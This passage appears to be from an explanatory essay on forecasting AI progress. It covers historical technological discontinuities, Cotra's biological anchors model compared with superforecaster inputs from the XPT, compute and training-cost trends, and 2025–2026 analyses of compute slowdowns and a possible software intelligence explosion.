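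Several of the large jumps came when a technology crossed a threshold. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes became faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, so years of improvement showed up in the record at once. AlexNet may be a smaller example of this. Convolutional networks had been getting better at recognising digits and road signs, but those gains could not appear in ImageNet's results until someone could train a network large enough for the task.

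Other jumps began a period of faster growth. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The error rate in the image recognition contest also kept falling much faster after AlexNet than before. A forecaster who treated AlexNet as a single leap and expected the old trend to resume would have missed most of the progress.

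The base rate forecasters should take from this work is disputed. Twelve of 38 trends is 32%, but AI Impacts treats that figure as an upper limit because it chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Large, robust jumps occurred on average once per thousand years of each trend. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts refers to an "extremely low base rate" and finds no convincing reason to expect a higher one for AI, though it calls the question open.

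Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged, mostly from their Wikipedia articles, that 12 had undergone a big jump. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives four in 50, or roughly 10%. For technologies that do jump, he put the chance of a jump at about 1% a year. He then raised the figures for AI to 30% and 2% a year, partly because of GPT-3, and admitted he had no principled method for this.

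The adjustment matters more than the data. Over 20 years, Sempere's unadjusted figures give about a 2% chance of a large jump:

0.10 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 0.02

His adjusted figures give 10%. Another difficulty, raised in a reply to his post, is that a broad field such as robotics contains many technologies and so has many chances to produce a jump. The rate therefore depends on whether AI counts as one technology or hundreds.

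Another commenter in the same discussion asked whether a sudden increase in spending could cause a jump. A secret $1 trillion project, at a time when the largest known projects cost about $100 million, would be 10,000 times as large. At the rate in *AI and Compute*, that is slightly less than four years of growth. With the corrected doubling time of six months, it is 6.6 years, still under AI Impacts' ten-year mark. The trend was already so steep that even an enormous project would have been only a few years ahead of it.

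### From compute to dates

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published the most detailed attempt to turn the compute trend into dates. Her "biological anchors" model estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. Its main steps are:

1. Estimate how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020, using six comparisons with biology. One is the computing a brain does by adulthood, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ in total. Another is all the computing done by animals' nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴¹.
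2. Give each comparison a weight and combine them into one probability distribution.
3. Forecast the price of computing, the money a developer would spend and the rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute needed.
4. For each year, find the probability that the affordable compute is enough.

Moravec had estimated only when a computer could run at the brain's speed. Cotra also considered the compute needed for training, which for AlexNet was a harder requirement to meet than the compute needed to run it. Her best guess was a 46% chance that the training compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050, and she took 2050 as her median date for its arrival. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

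The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people similar questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Eighty of them were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. About 30 superforecasters answered each of the questions that correspond to Cotra's inputs, and Hadshar compares their medians with her figures. One question was how much less compute a network would need to match AlexNet.

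| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Years for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Years for that cost to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |

These differences compound when cost is multiplied by FLOP per dollar. Extended to 2040, Cotra's figures give about 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP for the largest training run, and the superforecasters' give about 1.4 × 10²⁷, less than a ten-thousandth as much. Putting the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model moves its median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. Few superforecasters would have accepted the model anyway, since it gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with their inputs, and they said 3.75%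 when asked directly.

By 2023 computing was already cheaper than either forecast for 2024 or 2025, and the price was outside the superforecasters' 90% range. Part of their error came from the question, which was about retail prices, whereas Cotra allowed for large companies paying two to three times less. Some superforecasters also used old data and predicted prices higher than those already on offer.

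The forecasters' prediction for training costs proved wrong just as quickly. Epoch's estimate of the cost of the most expensive training run had passed $35 million by 2023, and Stanford's AI Index put the cost of Google's Gemini Ultra, announced that December, at about $190 million. Hadshar reports that many forecasters had estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor. Cotra had instead worked backwards from what a company might pay for such a valuable product.

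Cotra's figure of $1 billion was too high by 2023 standards, more than ten times Epoch's estimate at the time, and she had become less confident in it in 2022. Both forecasts missed on total compute. The superforecasters' two medians multiply to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the end of 2024, but Epoch estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training while the tournament was still running, had already used about 2.1 × 10²⁵. Cotra's inputs imply 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2025, about eight times Epoch's estimate for Grok 3, one of the largest models released early that year.

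These early results test only the starting points. The forecast dates depend much more on how fast spending and prices change over the following decades, and on how much compute transformative AI needs, which no one can yet check.

### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasters still start from compute but disagree about what happens when its growth slows. The simplest approach is to extend the trend. Epoch's *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025) did this and concluded that the largest projects would need hundreds of billions of dollars and gigawatts of electricity by 2030. The main reason to trust such forecasts is that the growth rate has held for more than a decade, through several changes of chip and network design, and people who predicted an early end to it have mostly been wrong.

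Spending on training can't keep multiplying forever. Cotra's model caps spending on a single training run at 1% of the largest economy's output, which for the United States is about $300 billion. Starting from $190 million at the end of 2023 and growing 2.4-fold a year, the cost would reach that cap in 2032. After that, compute could grow only about as fast as chips improve and the economy expands.

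*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. This length and training compute had both grown exponentially since 2019, and in the paper's model one grows in proportion to the other. If compute growth slows as OpenAI's spending plans implied, the model forecasts that AI would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than extrapolating the trend suggests. The model assumes that algorithms improve because companies invest in compute, so it rules out the possibility that software progress could speed up by itself.

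Other forecasters think that could happen. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that if AI systems take over AI research, each improvement could speed up the next enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Because this could happen on existing chips, it is a new version of the overhang argument in which AI finds the missing software. Davidson, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, puts the chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the chance that it would fit more than ten years into the same period at about 20%. The second outcome would be roughly a moderate discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale, a level AlexNet did not reach.

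Cunningham and colleagues set out the condition for such an acceleration. In their basic model, it depends on three effects, each measured as the percentage change that follows from a 1% improvement:

total = (effect of better algorithms on further discoveries) + (effect of AI ability on discoveries) × (effect of better algorithms on AI ability)

If the total is above 1, progress speeds up even if hardware and the number of researchers stay fixed. Suppose the first effect is 0.3, because new ideas become harder to find, and the other two are 0.5 and 1. The total is 0.3 + (0.5 × 1) = 0.8, so growth slows. If AI becomes more useful in research and the 0.5 rises to 0.8, the total is 0.3 + (0.8 × 1) = 1.1 and growth accelerates.

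They also made a rough estimate with real data, using an index of AI capabilities from Epoch. AI research could accelerate by itself only if each extra point on the index made it at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Over ten points, that is a 2.4-fold gain in productivity, compared with the fourfold gain required. The estimate depends on uncertain reports, but it suggests that AI research was not yet accelerating by itself in September 2026, although AI's effect on research productivity was growing.

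Much of the disagreement is over whether researchers, human or artificial, can keep finding better algorithms without more computers to test them on. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has so far depended on growing compute, and Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some methods bring gains only at large scale is a reason to expect this dependence to continue. Eth and Davidson's argument holds only if the dependence weakens once AI does the research. History can't settle the question because training compute has grown rapidly every year since AlexNet.
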